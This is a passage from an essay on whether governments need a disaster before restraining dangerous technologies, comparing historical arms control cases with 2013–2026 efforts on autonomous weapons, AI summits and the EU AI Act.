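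This finding supports both sides. People hide an opinion only if they expect others to condemn it, so insincere opposition is evidence of a norm. But the norm could collapse quickly if a popular leader made the opinion respectable. The researchers, in an article for the Lee Kuan Yew School of Public Policy (2022), point out that voting is secret, so hidden supporters of chemical warfare could back a president who favoured it. They count Assad among the leaders who held the norm insincerely. They also warn that norms often collapse after a shock to national security, and compare gas with torture, which the Bush administration began to excuse after the attacks of 11 September 2001. A disaster can therefore weaken a restraint or create one, depending on whether frightened people blame the weapon or want to use it.

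## 1868 to 1995: other technologies restrained with and without a disaster

The history of gas alone cannot show whether governments need a disaster before they restrain a technology, because both an early ban and a catastrophe came before the Chemical Weapons Convention. Other technologies offer clearer evidence, since governments sometimes agreed on limits before much harm had occurred and sometimes failed to agree on any after a disaster.

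### Explosive bullets

By 1867 Russia had a rifle bullet that exploded inside a human body. Its designers had first meant it for blowing up ammunition wagons. The Russian government offered to give it up if others did the same, and in 1868 it invited them to St Petersburg. Nineteen governments, nearly all European, renounced explosive projectiles lighter than 400 grams, a limit that exempted artillery shells. *A matter of time* (Sarah Percy and Neil Renic, *International Affairs*, 2025) treats this as the first attempt to ban a weapon before armies had used it widely.

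Britain insisted that the promise apply only in wars between the parties, which left it free to use such bullets in its empire. In the 1890s it began making the dum-dum, a bullet that expanded in the body instead of exploding. British ministers argued that the 1868 rule did not cover it, but they struggled to answer critics who said that it broke the spirit of the rule. At The Hague in 1899 the British delegate Sir John Ardagh defended the dum-dum by arguing that "a savage" would keep charging after two or three ordinary wounds. The other powers banned it anyway, partly because they expected the ban to hurt mainly Britain. Britain accepted the ban in 1907 to protect its reputation.

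Armies have mostly followed both rules. Aircraft gunners fired explosive bullets at other aircraft in both world wars, and some snipers fired them at men on the Eastern Front in the Second World War, but explosive bullets never became ordinary infantry ammunition.

### Antarctica, space and germs

Twelve governments signed the Antarctic Treaty in December 1959. Seven of them claimed parts of the continent, and the claims of Argentina, Britain and Chile overlapped. In 1952 Argentine troops had fired over the heads of a British party at Hope Bay, but nobody had fought a war over Antarctica. The treaty set the claims aside, banned military bases, weapons tests and nuclear explosions, and let observers from the main parties enter any station at any time. Its military rules have held. They were easy to accept because armies had little use for the continent, and scientists from the same twelve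 countries had just spent a year and a half working there together.

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids governments to put nuclear weapons into orbit or on the Moon, but it does not cover missiles that only pass through space. The superpowers gave up little, because they kept those missiles, and a warhead in orbit costs more than a missile in a silo and is over its target only some of the time. They also had some warning of the harm. In July 1962 the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb about 400 kilometres above the Pacific, and the radiation damaged several satellites. Nobody inspects satellites before launch, but no government is known to have broken the ban. In 2024 American officials said that Russia was developing a nuclear weapon to destroy satellites. Russia denied this and vetoed a Security Council resolution that would have reaffirmed the ban.

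The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 is a less clear example of foresight, because Japan had spread plague and other diseases in China during the Second World War. But germs had never been a regular weapon, and American officials doubted they would be much use on a battlefield. The treaty bans making and storing biological weapons but has no inspectors. A government that suspects cheating can complain to the Security Council, where the suspect may hold a veto.

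The Soviet Union helped to draft that treaty and then secretly broke it. From the 1970s an organisation called Biopreparat employed tens of thousands of people to develop germ weapons, many of them in institutes that looked civilian. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The leak could have been the shock that led to inspections for germ weapons, but Soviet officials hid the cause by blaming tainted meat. Defectors described the programme from 1989 onwards, and President Boris Yeltsin admitted the military's responsibility for the Sverdlovsk deaths in 1992. Governments later negotiated over inspections for years, until the United States rejected the draft in 2001.

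This record doesn't mean that every ban needs inspectors. *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (Scharre and Lamberth, 2022), a study of why some limits on weapons last, argues that success depends on whether each side can see enough of what the other is doing. Nobody can hide a military base in Antarctica for long, but a germ weapons laboratory is hard to identify because it looks much like a vaccine laboratory.

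### Blinding lasers

By the 1980s armies were using lasers to measure distances and guide bombs, and several were studying lasers that would burn the retinas of enemy soldiers. In 1986 Sweden and Switzerland asked an international Red Cross conference to declare blinding soldiers this way illegal. Louise Doswald-Beck, a Red Cross lawyer who took part in the later negotiations, recalls in *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (1996) that most governments knew nothing of these weapons and thought they were science fiction. A few that wanted them objected, and the conference only asked governments to take care in developing new weapons. Sweden met the same indifference when it raised the issue at the UN.

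The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) then held four meetings of laser specialists, eye doctors, psychologists and lawyers between 1989 and 1991. Opponents of a ban said it was better to be blinded than killed, so one meeting compared blindness with other war wounds. The experts disagreed about whether existing law prohibited blinding lasers, but most recommended a new protocol to the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty designed to let governments add rules for one weapon at a time.

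In 1993, public anger about land mines led France to ask for a conference to review the 1980 treaty, which created a chance to add a new protocol. Other governments did not want to distract the conference from mines, so Sweden had to press hard before they would allow any time for one.

#### The pamphlet

In September 1994 the ICRC published an eight-page brochure called *Blinding Weapons: Gas 1918 … Lasers 1990s?* Its cover showed soldiers blinded by gas in the First World War. The campaigners had no well-known victims of lasers to show, so they had to construct a shock. Renic, writing for the Red Cross in 2021, calls this "borrowed" shock and thinks it helped persuade reluctant governments, along with the fear that armies were about to deploy blinding lasers.

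The comparison was not exact, because most soldiers blinded by mustard gas recovered their sight within weeks, whereas a laser burn to the retina is permanent. But the image of blinded soldiers mattered more than the medical details. Inter Press Service described eyeless men walking hand in hand from the trenches and blamed their blindness on phosgene, which attacks the lungs.

The pamphlet's influence is easy to overstate, because twelve of the thirteen governments that spoke about lasers at a preparatory meeting a month before it appeared had already approved of a ban. By January 1995 twenty-five governments supported a protocol, and only the United States opposed having one at all. The pamphlet probably had more effect outside the conference. It gave the ICRC something short to hand to ministries, newspapers and possible allies, and the World Medical Association, the World Blind Union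 and veterans' groups joined the campaign.

#### Two weapons for sale

In the spring of 1995 a Chinese company, Norinco, advertised a portable laser at an arms fair in South-East Asia. Its leaflet said the laser would "injure or dizzy" the eyes of enemy soldiers. The American army was preparing to buy a rifle-mounted laser, the Laser Countermeasure System, which could blind people up to a kilometre away. Doswald-Beck thinks these developments helped the campaign, because ministries could no longer treat the danger as remote.

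ICRC (2019), a post by Renic on the organisation's blog, sets out the general problem, which David Collingridge described in 1980. While a technology is new enough to control, people know too little about its harms to justify controlling it, and by the time they know more, it has become hard to control. Renic suggests acting at the moment of "viability", when a battle-ready version seems close. The laser ban fits this well. In 1986 it was too early to interest anyone in a ban, and a few years after 1995 armies might have had thousands of laser weapons. But the time to act was short, and Sweden and the ICRC could use it only because they had spent nine years preparing.

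The American position changed that summer. In May Human Rights Watch reported on ten American laser programmes, and in July 51 members of Congress wrote to the defence secretary, William Perry, supporting a ban. According to Human Rights Watch's *Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995), the government approved a contract for fifty of the rifle lasers on 31 August. The next day Perry announced that his department prohibited lasers "specifically designed to cause permanent blindness of unenhanced vision" and supported the negotiations.

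The Americans were giving up little. By some estimates they had spent more than $400 million on such lasers, and they had not fully fielded one. Each rifle laser would have cost $85,000 to $100,000. Human Rights Watch interviewed people in the programmes and concluded that the lasers would add little in a major war. It was campaigning for a ban and had reason to play down their value, but the lack of a usable weapon after so much spending supports its judgement.

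#### What the protocol says

Delegates meeting in Vienna from 25 September to 13 October 1995 argued over the meaning of "specifically designed". The French delegation took the phrase to mean "exclusively designed", while the Americans said it also covered a weapon that had blinding as one of several functions. The ICRC asked the delegates to write the American meaning into the text, so the protocol prohibits lasers designed to blind "as their sole combat function or as one of their combat functions". This avoided the kind of loophole that the words "sole object" had left in the 1899 gas declaration.

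The protocol had other gaps. Britain and the United States feared that soldiers who accidentally blinded someone with a rangefinder would face war crimes charges, so it contains no general ban on blinding and only requires governments to take "all feasible precautions" against it. Ten governments wanted to ban production, but four refused because that would require inspections, which the delegates had no time to negotiate. The delegates did ban transferring the weapon to anyone else. As with gas after 1925, a government could still legally make and store it.

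The ban also protects only the naked eye and eyes behind spectacles or contact lenses. A laser aimed at binoculars would leave them intact and blind the person using them. Doswald-Beck argues that the protocol cannot excuse this because the blinding would be deliberate, but the text is unclear. Governments at first did more than the text required. The Pentagon cancelled the rifle laser on 5 October, and Norinco seems to have withdrawn its model.

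The protocol banning blinding lasers took effect on 30 July 1998 (Disarmament Diplomacy, *Blinding Lasers Ban Enters Into Force*, 1998), and 110 countries had joined by July 2024 (The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law). DSIAC's *Russia Reportedly Tests Prohibited Blinding Laser Weaponry in Donbas* (2018) reports that at least six Ukrainian soldiers had suffered serious eye damage from suspected laser weapons since 2016. Nobody has independently confirmed the cause, and no army openly fields a laser for blinding people.

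#### Was the ban really in advance?

Doswald-Beck calls the protocol on blinding lasers the first ban since 1868 on a weapon that nobody had used in battle, but that is doubtful. Human Rights Watch quotes American military intelligence as saying that laser eye injuries were "highly probable" in the Iran–Iraq War, and according to a 1997 CIA document, Iraqi lasers injured the eyes of more than 4,000 Iranian soldiers. Laser Wars' *That Time the Soviet Union Allegedly Used Lasers to Blind Mujahideen Fighters* describes a former Soviet soldier who said in 1986 that he had used a vehicle-mounted laser to blind Afghan villagers. The public hardly knew about these cases, so they could not have served as a shock. Still, it is more accurate to say that blinding lasers were banned before most people outside the armies noticed their use than to say they were banned before use.

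The same Vienna conference also tried to tighten the rules on land mines, but it completed only the laser protocol, according to SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute. Mines had killed and maimed far more people than laser weapons, and the public cared much more about them, but armies owned millions of mines and relied on them.

### Hiroshima and the Baruch Plan

The atomic bomb killed roughly 140,000 people in Hiroshima by the end of 1945, and governments immediately tried to bring the technology under international control. In March 1946, the American Acheson-Lilienthal Report proposed a United Nations authority that would own the world's uranium mines, refineries and reactors, supply fuel to national power plants, and inspect them.

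BlueDot Impact's *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements* reprints parts of a study of this episode. Such a plan would normally have seemed naive. The study attributes its support to the widespread belief that any future war would be atomic, the recent experience of a terrible war, America's new influence, and campaigning by the scientists who had made the bomb. It describes that support as "tenuous and fleeting", weakened by secrecy, muddled policy and security fears.

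President Truman's negotiator, the financier Bernard Baruch, presented a stricter version to the UN in June 1946. Governments that broke the rules would face punishment that no country could veto, and the United States would keep its bombs until the system was working. The Soviet Union, which was building its own bomb, wanted the American bombs destroyed first and did not want foreigners controlling its industry. It abstained when the UN's atomic commission voted in December 1946, later blocked the plan in the Security Council, and tested its first bomb in August 1949.

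Hiroshima made governments willing to discuss radical ideas, but it also showed them how valuable the weapon was. The United States did not want to disarm first, and the Soviet Union did not want to remain without a bomb. This is strong evidence that a disaster alone is not enough to produce restraint.

The shock of Hiroshima may still have had a slower effect. Irregular Warfare Initiative's *What Makes a Weapon Too Horrific to Use?* calls the nuclear taboo the most prominent of the norms that limit weapons, and the bombing very likely contributed to it. In 1960 John F. Kennedy warned that ten, fifteen or twenty countries might have the bomb by the end of 1964, but only nine have it today. Alliances, inspections and export controls also help explain why the number is so low, and governments set up most of these long after 1945.

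### The Cuban Missile Crisis

In October 1962 the United States and the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. The following June they agreed to set up a hotline between Washington and Moscow, and in August they and Britain signed a treaty that banned nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water. The Option Space, a newsletter on AI and geopolitics, suggests that these agreements prepared the way for the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 and the first limits on long-range missiles in 1972.

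The hotline is the clearest result of the crisis, because slow messages had made the crisis more dangerous. The test ban had other causes too. The three governments had been negotiating one since 1958, and people had feared fallout since 1954, when an American test contaminated the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. The crisis frightened the leaders and made them more willing to finish the treaty. They banned the tests that each side could detect from a distance, but left out underground tests because they could not agree on how many inspections to allow. France and China stayed outside the treaty and tested in the atmosphere until 1974 and 1980, respectively.

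### Three Mile Island and Chernobyl

On 28 March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Very little radiation escaped, and nobody died at the time, but about 140,000 people left their homes. *The China Syndrome*, a film about a cover-up at a nuclear plant, had opened twelve days earlier. The United States tightened its rules, and the industry founded its own inspection body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations.

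No treaty followed. The Option Space explains that the damage stayed inside the United States and revealed faults that Americans could fix themselves. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) revised its voluntary standards and in 1982 began sending safety reviewers to plants whose governments invited them.

On 26 April 1986, a reactor exploded at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine and spread fallout over much of Europe. The Soviet government said nothing until workers at a Swedish power station detected the radiation two days later. By the end of September, governments had adopted two conventions, one requiring countries to warn others of a nuclear accident that might affect them and the other arranging help after an accident.

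The IAEA made this speed possible. Both blocs already belonged to it, it had engineers and lawyers on staff, and it had issued voluntary guidelines on both subjects in 1984 and 1985, which the negotiators could build on. The conventions were also easier to agree on because they required little of governments. They did not regulate how reactors were built or run, and a binding treaty on safety itself came only in 1994. In 2017 a cloud of radioactive ruthenium drifted across Europe, and scientists traced it to the southern Urals, but Russia denied that it came from there. This suggests that even the duty to warn depends on a government's willingness to admit an accident.

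The 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan received the same top rating on the international scale as Chernobyl, but the action plan that followed was not binding.

### The ozone hole

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, would destroy the ozone that shields people from ultraviolet light. For ten years the chemical industry resisted international limits. In May 1985 British scientists reported that the ozone over Antarctica was thinning sharply every spring, and in September 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which limited CFC production.

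The Option Space calls the ozone hole a warning shot that worked because so much preparation had already been done. The UN's environment programme had been preparing a treaty for years, and governments had signed a general convention on ozone in March 1985, two months before the discovery became public. The American company DuPont, which expected to profit from substitutes for CFCs, dropped its opposition. President Reagan disliked regulation, but his secretary of state, George Shultz, found the science convincing.

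The Montreal Protocol also gave governments reasons to stay in. According to Third Bit's *Lessons from Ozone* (2026), a country that refused to join could not import the controlled chemicals. Poorer countries saw the limits as a way of keeping them poor, until members set up a fund in 1990 to pay for the change. By 2023 the fund had paid out more than $4 billion, with China among the largest recipients. Governments have since phased out 98 per cent of the chemicals compared with 1990 levels. No inspectors tour the factories, but anyone can measure the gases in the air. In 2018 scientists reported a rise in emissions of one CFC, which they later traced largely to eastern China. Emissions then fell again.

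### The cases side by side

| Case | Disaster first? | Agreement? | Inspected? | Kept? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explosive bullets, 1868 | No | Yes | No | Mostly |
| Antarctica, 1959 | No | Yes | Yes, at any time | Yes |
| Nuclear weapons in space, 1967 | No, but a damaging test | Yes | Not in orbit | Yes, as far as anyone knows |
| Biological weapons, 1972 | Japanese attacks thirty years before | Yes | No | Soviet Union broke it in secret |
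| Blinding lasers, 1995 | No, but little-known injuries | Yes | No | Mostly; suspected use in Ukraine |
| Atomic energy, 1946 | Yes, Hiroshima and Nagasaki | No | Planned | – |
| Hotline and test ban, 1963 | Near miss | Yes | No, but tests detectable from afar | Yes, by those who joined |
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | Yes, with little harm | No treaty | Voluntary visits | – |
| Chernobyl, 1986 | Yes | Two conventions | No | Mostly; disputed leak in 2017 |
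| Ozone, 1987 | Damage found, few known victims | Yes | Reports and air measurements | Yes, with some illegal production |

### The case for acting early

Percy and Renic compare three attempts to regulate a weapon in advance: explosive bullets, lasers, and bombing from the air, which governments restricted in 1899 and then carried out on a vast scale. They accept that early rules are hard to write, because nobody knows how the weapon will develop, and hard to win support for, because there are no victims yet. Campaigners therefore construct a shock, as the ICRC did with lasers.

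These cases also cast doubt on the common assumption that governments never regulate a useful weapon. A government may support a ban because it fears that the weapon will help its rivals more. That helps explain why Britain had come to support the ban on bombing from balloons by 1907, and why the other powers were so keen to ban dum-dum bullets.

Their main conclusion is that people should judge an early rule both by whether it restrained the weapon and by what later negotiators built on it. The 1868 rule helped produce the ban on expanding bullets, and later lawyers could cite even the failed rules on bombing. Price made the same argument about gas, and the Geneva debates of 1925 support it.

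Percy and Renic's argument is persuasive about how law grows, but it makes early rules hard to fault. If a broken rule counts as a foundation for a later one, a sceptic has to wait indefinitely to show that it was useless. They acknowledge that progress is not guaranteed and cite nuclear arms control as a case of rules decaying. Their method leaves out attempts that never became rules, such as Russia's 1899 proposals to freeze muskets and gunpowder, which left almost nothing to build on. The rules' later usefulness to lawyers also did not help the people bombed in 1940.

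### Five conditions for a useful shock

The Option Space looked at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl, the ozone hole and Covid-19 to judge whether an AI disaster would lead to treaties. It concludes that a shock is more likely to produce an agreement when five conditions already hold:

- An institution exists that has expertise and that governments trust to bring them together.
- The cause of the harm is clear.
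- The harm crosses borders.
- Governments' political interests point the same way.
- Somebody has a workable solution ready.

Chernobyl met all five. Three Mile Island did not harm other countries. Covid-19 harmed every country, and the World Health Organization already existed, but governments quarrelled over where the virus came from and bought up vaccines for their own people. The pandemic treaty of 2025 took more than three years to negotiate, has no means of enforcement and does not include the United States.

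Some cases outside the survey also fit. In 1957 a tank of nuclear waste exploded at the Soviet Mayak plant in the Urals, contaminating a large area. Few people abroad knew about it, and no agreement followed. The anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk was a similar case.

Other cases fit the conditions badly. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol before the cause of the ozone hole was clear, acting on the older theory and a strong suspicion. The expedition that firmly tied the hole to CFCs announced its results two weeks later. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline without any institution to bring them together, because two governments can talk to each other directly. The fourth condition is also close to circular, since the usual sign that governments' interests were aligned is that they reached an agreement. The Option Space calls its list a rough map, not a way of predicting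 events. The list is sensible as a set of things worth preparing, and the first and last conditions are the ones people can work on before anything goes wrong.

### What ten cases can prove

Antarctica shows that governments can reach an agreement without a disaster and keep it. Hiroshima shows that a great disaster does not guarantee an agreement. These conclusions do not depend on how the cases were chosen, because one example is enough to establish each of them.

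Four of the five early agreements in the table held fairly well, but we can't conclude that 80 per cent of all early agreements do. People remember and write about the treaties that governments signed much more than the proposals that died in committee or the disasters that changed nothing. Even Percy and Renic's research drew on six cases, according to a University of Oxford seminar notice. Some of those were regulated during or after wide use, but the article presents the three early ones. Nobody has a full list of dangerous technologies from which to draw a fair sample.

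The cases also influenced one another, so the ten provide less evidence than ten independent cases would. The delegates of 1899 knew the 1868 declaration, the campaign against blinding lasers drew on the existing horror of gas, and the conventions adopted after Chernobyl grew out of guidelines written after Three Mile Island. Several entries in the "disaster first?" column could also reasonably be classified differently, and changing two or three would alter the pattern.

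The largest problem is that the early agreements mostly covered things that governments did not badly want. Scharre and Lamberth consider a weapon's military value the most important influence on whether states will accept limits, though they warn against concluding that useful weapons can never be banned. Neither they nor Sean Watts and Rebecca Crootof, the legal scholars whose lists of factors they review, treat a prior disaster as necessary for success. So foresight may have worked in Antarctica and in orbit because governments had little to give up there, and the shock of Hiroshima may have failed to produce similar restraint because nuclear weapons were so valuable to them.

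Separating the effect of a disaster from the effect of a technology's value to governments would require comparing technologies that governments valued equally, only some of which had caused a disaster. The Vienna conference of 1995 offers only a rough comparison. Delegates banned blinding lasers, which had no victims and had provoked no public anger, but did not ban mines, which had done harm and caused outrage. The campaign against mines won a treaty two years later, but the United States, Russia and China wanted to keep their mines and did not sign it.

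## 2013 to 2026: attempts to agree AI rules in advance

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2013 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the treaty they used to ban blinding lasers in 1995. By December 2026 those talks had produced no binding rule. Governments have also adopted several texts on AI in general, a few of which are law. Those laws mostly restrict how people use AI, and promises about how companies develop it have been almost entirely voluntary.

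### The campaign against autonomous weapons

Human Rights Watch called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons in November 2012, and in April 2013 it and other groups launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. Governments reacted quickly by diplomatic standards. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* records that members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) agreed in 2013 to hold an informal meeting of experts, and held three between 2014 and 2016. A formal Group of Governmental Experts began work in 2017. In 2019 it agreed on eleven non-binding guiding principles, which affirm that the laws of war apply to these weapons and that people remain responsible for using them.

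Campaigners against autonomous weapons argue that software cannot reliably tell a civilian from a soldier, or a surrendering soldier from one who is fighting. They expect courts to struggle to hold anyone responsible when a machine kills the wrong person. They also think it is wrong in itself to let a machine decide to kill a person. This last objection is the closest to a taboo, because it would still apply if the weapons were accurate.

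Supporters of autonomous weapons reply that a machine does not panic or take revenge, and might kill fewer civilians. Russia made a version of this argument at a preparatory meeting in September 2026, transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. It resembles the claim in the 1920s that gas was humane. ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) answers that the most technologically advanced wars have brought civilians "widespread and indiscriminate devastation". This is limited evidence against autonomous weapons, because people still chose most of the targets in those wars. But the supporters have no battlefield figures either, whereas Fries and Haldane could cite hospital statistics.

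The Red Cross asks governments to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people directly and those whose effects are unpredictable. It would allow others, with limits on the kinds of target and on where, for how long and on what scale armies may use them. A ship's gun that automatically shoots down incoming missiles would probably remain legal.

Campaigners have tried to create a shock themselves. In Geneva in November 2017, Stuart Russell and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from AI, showed *Slaughterbots*, a short film in which swarms of palm-sized drones kill politicians and students. The campaign against blinding lasers could evoke men whom gas had really blinded, but this film and the phrase "killer robots" draw on science fiction, which probably attracts attention but also makes the danger easier to dismiss. Some governments have noticed the strategy.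 In September 2026 India asked the CCW's members to avoid stigmatising emerging technologies.

### How "negotiate" became "elaborate"

The CCW works by consensus, so one government can block a decision. In November 2024, Russia refused to confirm the rules of procedure unless members restricted observers, so the meeting went ahead informally (Varella, 2024, *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society*). Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report* links such tactics to the difficulty of finding a country willing to chair the 2026 review conference.

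In October 2023 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, and the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross, Mirjana Spoljaric, asked governments to conclude a binding treaty on autonomous weapons by 2026. The members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) instead gave its expert group three years to write elements of an "instrument", without deciding whether it would be binding. The group met formally for 30 days under a Dutch ambassador, Robert in den Bosch, and adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026. The report defines the weapons, says that complying with the law requires human judgement and control, and lists precautions for armies to take. Austria complained that a few delegations had forced fundamental changes at the last minute. Panama regretted losing the guidance on how to apply human control.

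The review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November. The campaign counted 130 countries in favour of a binding instrument and about a dozen against, including the United States, Israel and Russia (Edwards, *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*, 2026). Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed opening negotiations (ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026). Russia blocked the agenda on the first day because of a dispute over the European Union's right to speak, and delegates spent the whole week in informal session.

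Magnus Løvold works for Lex International, an advocacy group that wants a treaty. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, follows the text as it weakened:

- Early in the week, a clear majority backed negotiating a legally binding protocol by 2028.
- By Thursday evening, the draft included "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate".
- On Friday afternoon, delegates saw a proposal for a "framework protocol" that would largely restate existing law. Few of them knew what a framework protocol was.
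- At about two o'clock on Saturday morning, the draft spoke of negotiating "an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions", and no longer said that it would be binding.
- By half past three, after Russia objected, delegates had removed both "negotiate" and the mention of prohibitions.

The members agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" during 2027 and 2028. The conference's president, Julien Thoni, told reporters that the work should establish which weapons the laws of war forbid and which ones governments can regulate, according to The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026). In the meantime, the agreement does not require governments to stop building or using any weapons. The members have yet to decide the instrument's legal force, which will also require consensus.

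Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement". That description fits the September report better than the November decision. In the report, the United States and Russia accepted a common definition and a need for human judgement and control, whereas the decision added little except a timetable.

### The Russian and American positions

Russia says that existing law is enough and that it sees no convincing case for "preventive" restrictions. It accepts human control but wants each government to choose the form. It also insists that the CCW is the only proper place for these talks, a position that benefits Russia because it can block any decision there. Løvold reports corridor talk that the Russian delegation had no instructions from Moscow to accept any negotiations.

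In public the United States was more accommodating. It praised the September report and asked for a mandate of several years, specialist subgroups and voluntary exchanges about how armies apply the law. It wanted to clarify existing rules before anyone wrote new ones. It had already favoured voluntary measures in 2023, when it launched a non-binding Political Declaration on responsible military use of AI, which more than fifty governments have endorsed. Løvold blames both powers for weakening the text, but by his account Russia raised the last objections.

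Campaigners now want a treaty outside the CCW. In *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026), Tariq Rauf, a former International Atomic Energy Agency official, compares this to the Oslo process, through which willing governments banned cluster munitions in 2008 without the main military powers. Rauf expects the choice to depend on whether the next two years of talks achieve anything. South Africa, which supports negotiations, warned that moving them would divide governments further.

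A treaty among willing states would be quick to write and might stigmatise the weapons among countries that never joined, but it would leave out the armies most likely to use them. Such a ban can also weaken when its members feel threatened. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided to leave the land mine treaty because they feared Russia, which had never joined.

The need for consensus cannot be the only obstacle to rules on autonomous weapons, because governments banned blinding lasers under the same requirement in Vienna in 1995. Armies expect far more from autonomous weapons than they did from those lasers.

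### Would a ban still come first?

A ban on autonomous weapons would probably come after their first use. Since the 1990s, Israel has sold a drone that searches for radar stations and dives into them. In 2021 a UN panel reported that Turkish-made drones in Libya had been able to attack retreating fighters without a link to an operator, although it did not establish that they had killed anyone that way.

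Ukraine has produced more direct evidence. On 6 July 2026 a small Russian winged drone crashed into a wall near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, and the debris killed three civilians. Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026), citing the *New York Times*, reports that Ukrainian investigators examined the wreckage of this and other drones and believe they can prove that Russia lets AI choose the final target. The investigators had an interest in that conclusion because Ukraine is a party to the war. Ukrainian forces also use such software. Radio Svoboda, the Ukrainian service of Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty, quotes a Ukrainian who praises AI that can spot a target a kilometre away before the operator sees it. The article's headline describes the system as finding and striking "without the operator".

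In its June paper, the Red Cross therefore makes the narrower claim that governments should act before the use of autonomous weapons becomes widespread, as it says they did with lasers. The paper calls these weapons "already a reality". The Irish Times' *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports an August warning that "we are now dangerously close to crossing a moral red line", which suggests that the line has not yet been crossed. The two statements are compatible if the line is the routine use of machines that pick out people to kill. Activists cited by ABC News also say that armies have used such drones only in selected cases. A ban could still come before widespread use, although the weapons already exist.

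The war in Ukraine has also made a ban harder to win. Both armies face daily jamming that cuts the radio link between pilot and drone, and software that can finish an attack alone solves that problem. *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones* (McAuliffe, 2026) describes the fighting as accelerating the technology. Governments banned blinding lasers before armies depended on them, but it may already be too late to do the same with drones that can finish an attack alone.

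Deaths from autonomous weapons also do little to create a shock. Gas leaves injuries to the lungs or skin that identify the weapon, and people far away can understand them from a photograph. A person killed by an autonomous drone looks the same as one killed by a human pilot, and investigators need the wreckage, and often the software, to tell the difference. Drones of all kinds kill civilians in Ukraine and Sudan, and people are outraged by the killing but pay little attention to who or what chose the target.

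### The summits since Bletchley Park

The best-known talks on AI in general began in November 2023 at Bletchley Park in England, where the British government brought together 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union. Their declaration acknowledged that the most capable models might cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". It committed them to study the risks and cooperate, but these commitments were too general for anyone to show that a country had broken them. The summit's most useful product was a scientific report on AI safety, led by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio.

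At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Microsoft, Meta and the Chinese firm Zhipu AI, went further than any government had. Each promised to publish a framework defining the level of risk it would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risk below that level. This was a limit on development, but each company set its own threshold, judged whether it had reached it, and could rewrite it. By 2025 METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, had counted twelve companies with published frameworks.

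Governments at Seoul agreed to work towards shared risk thresholds, though China did not sign that statement. They dropped the idea as the summits turned to other subjects. The Paris summit of February 2025 concentrated on investment and access. About sixty countries, including China and India, signed its declaration, but the United States and Britain refused. The American vice-president, JD Vance, warned there against excessive regulation. At New Delhi in February 2026, more than eighty governments, including the United States and China, endorsed a declaration, but it too was voluntary and dealt mainly with spreading the benefits of AI.

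More governments signed the summit declarations as the commitments became weaker. But the summits also gave governments regular contact and a shared scientific report, which could be useful later, as the voluntary guidelines on nuclear accidents were after Chernobyl.

### Human control of nuclear weapons

On 16 November 2024, in Lima, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France had already made such a promise in 2022, and American officials had publicly asked China and Russia to match it.

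The statement is the clearest limit on AI that the two leading AI powers had agreed by then, but it is a very small one. Each government published its own account of the meeting, and neither signed a treaty or accepted any checks. Both sides can still use AI to interpret radar signals or advise a president who has ten minutes to decide. Neither government is known to have planned to hand that decision to AI, so they probably gave up nothing they wanted. The statement could still be useful, as the ban on nuclear weapons in orbit was, because a limit that both leaders had endorsed would be harder to abandon.

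### Binding law in Europe

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the European Union, produced the first binding international treaty on AI, the Framework Convention. The treaty opened for signature in September 2024, and the first signatories included the European Union, Britain and the United States. It needed five ratifications to take effect, three of them from the Council's own members.

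Parties must ensure that AI systems respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law, assess the risks and give people a way to complain. They must apply these rules to public authorities, but each may choose other measures for private companies. The treaty does not cover national defence and lets governments exempt work that protects national security. Parties need only assess whether some uses require a moratorium or a ban, and the treaty itself prohibits no particular system.

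The European Union's AI Act is much stricter. It took effect in August 2024, and its list of prohibited practices began to apply on 2 February 2025. The original list forbids, among other things:

- manipulating people in ways that cause significant harm;
- scoring people on their social behaviour and then treating them unfairly because of it;
- predicting that someone will commit a crime solely from a profile of their personality;
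- building facial recognition databases by collecting images indiscriminately from the internet or security cameras;
- inferring the emotions of employees or pupils, except for medical or safety reasons.

Companies can face fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The Act does not apply to systems that serve only military, defence or national security purposes.

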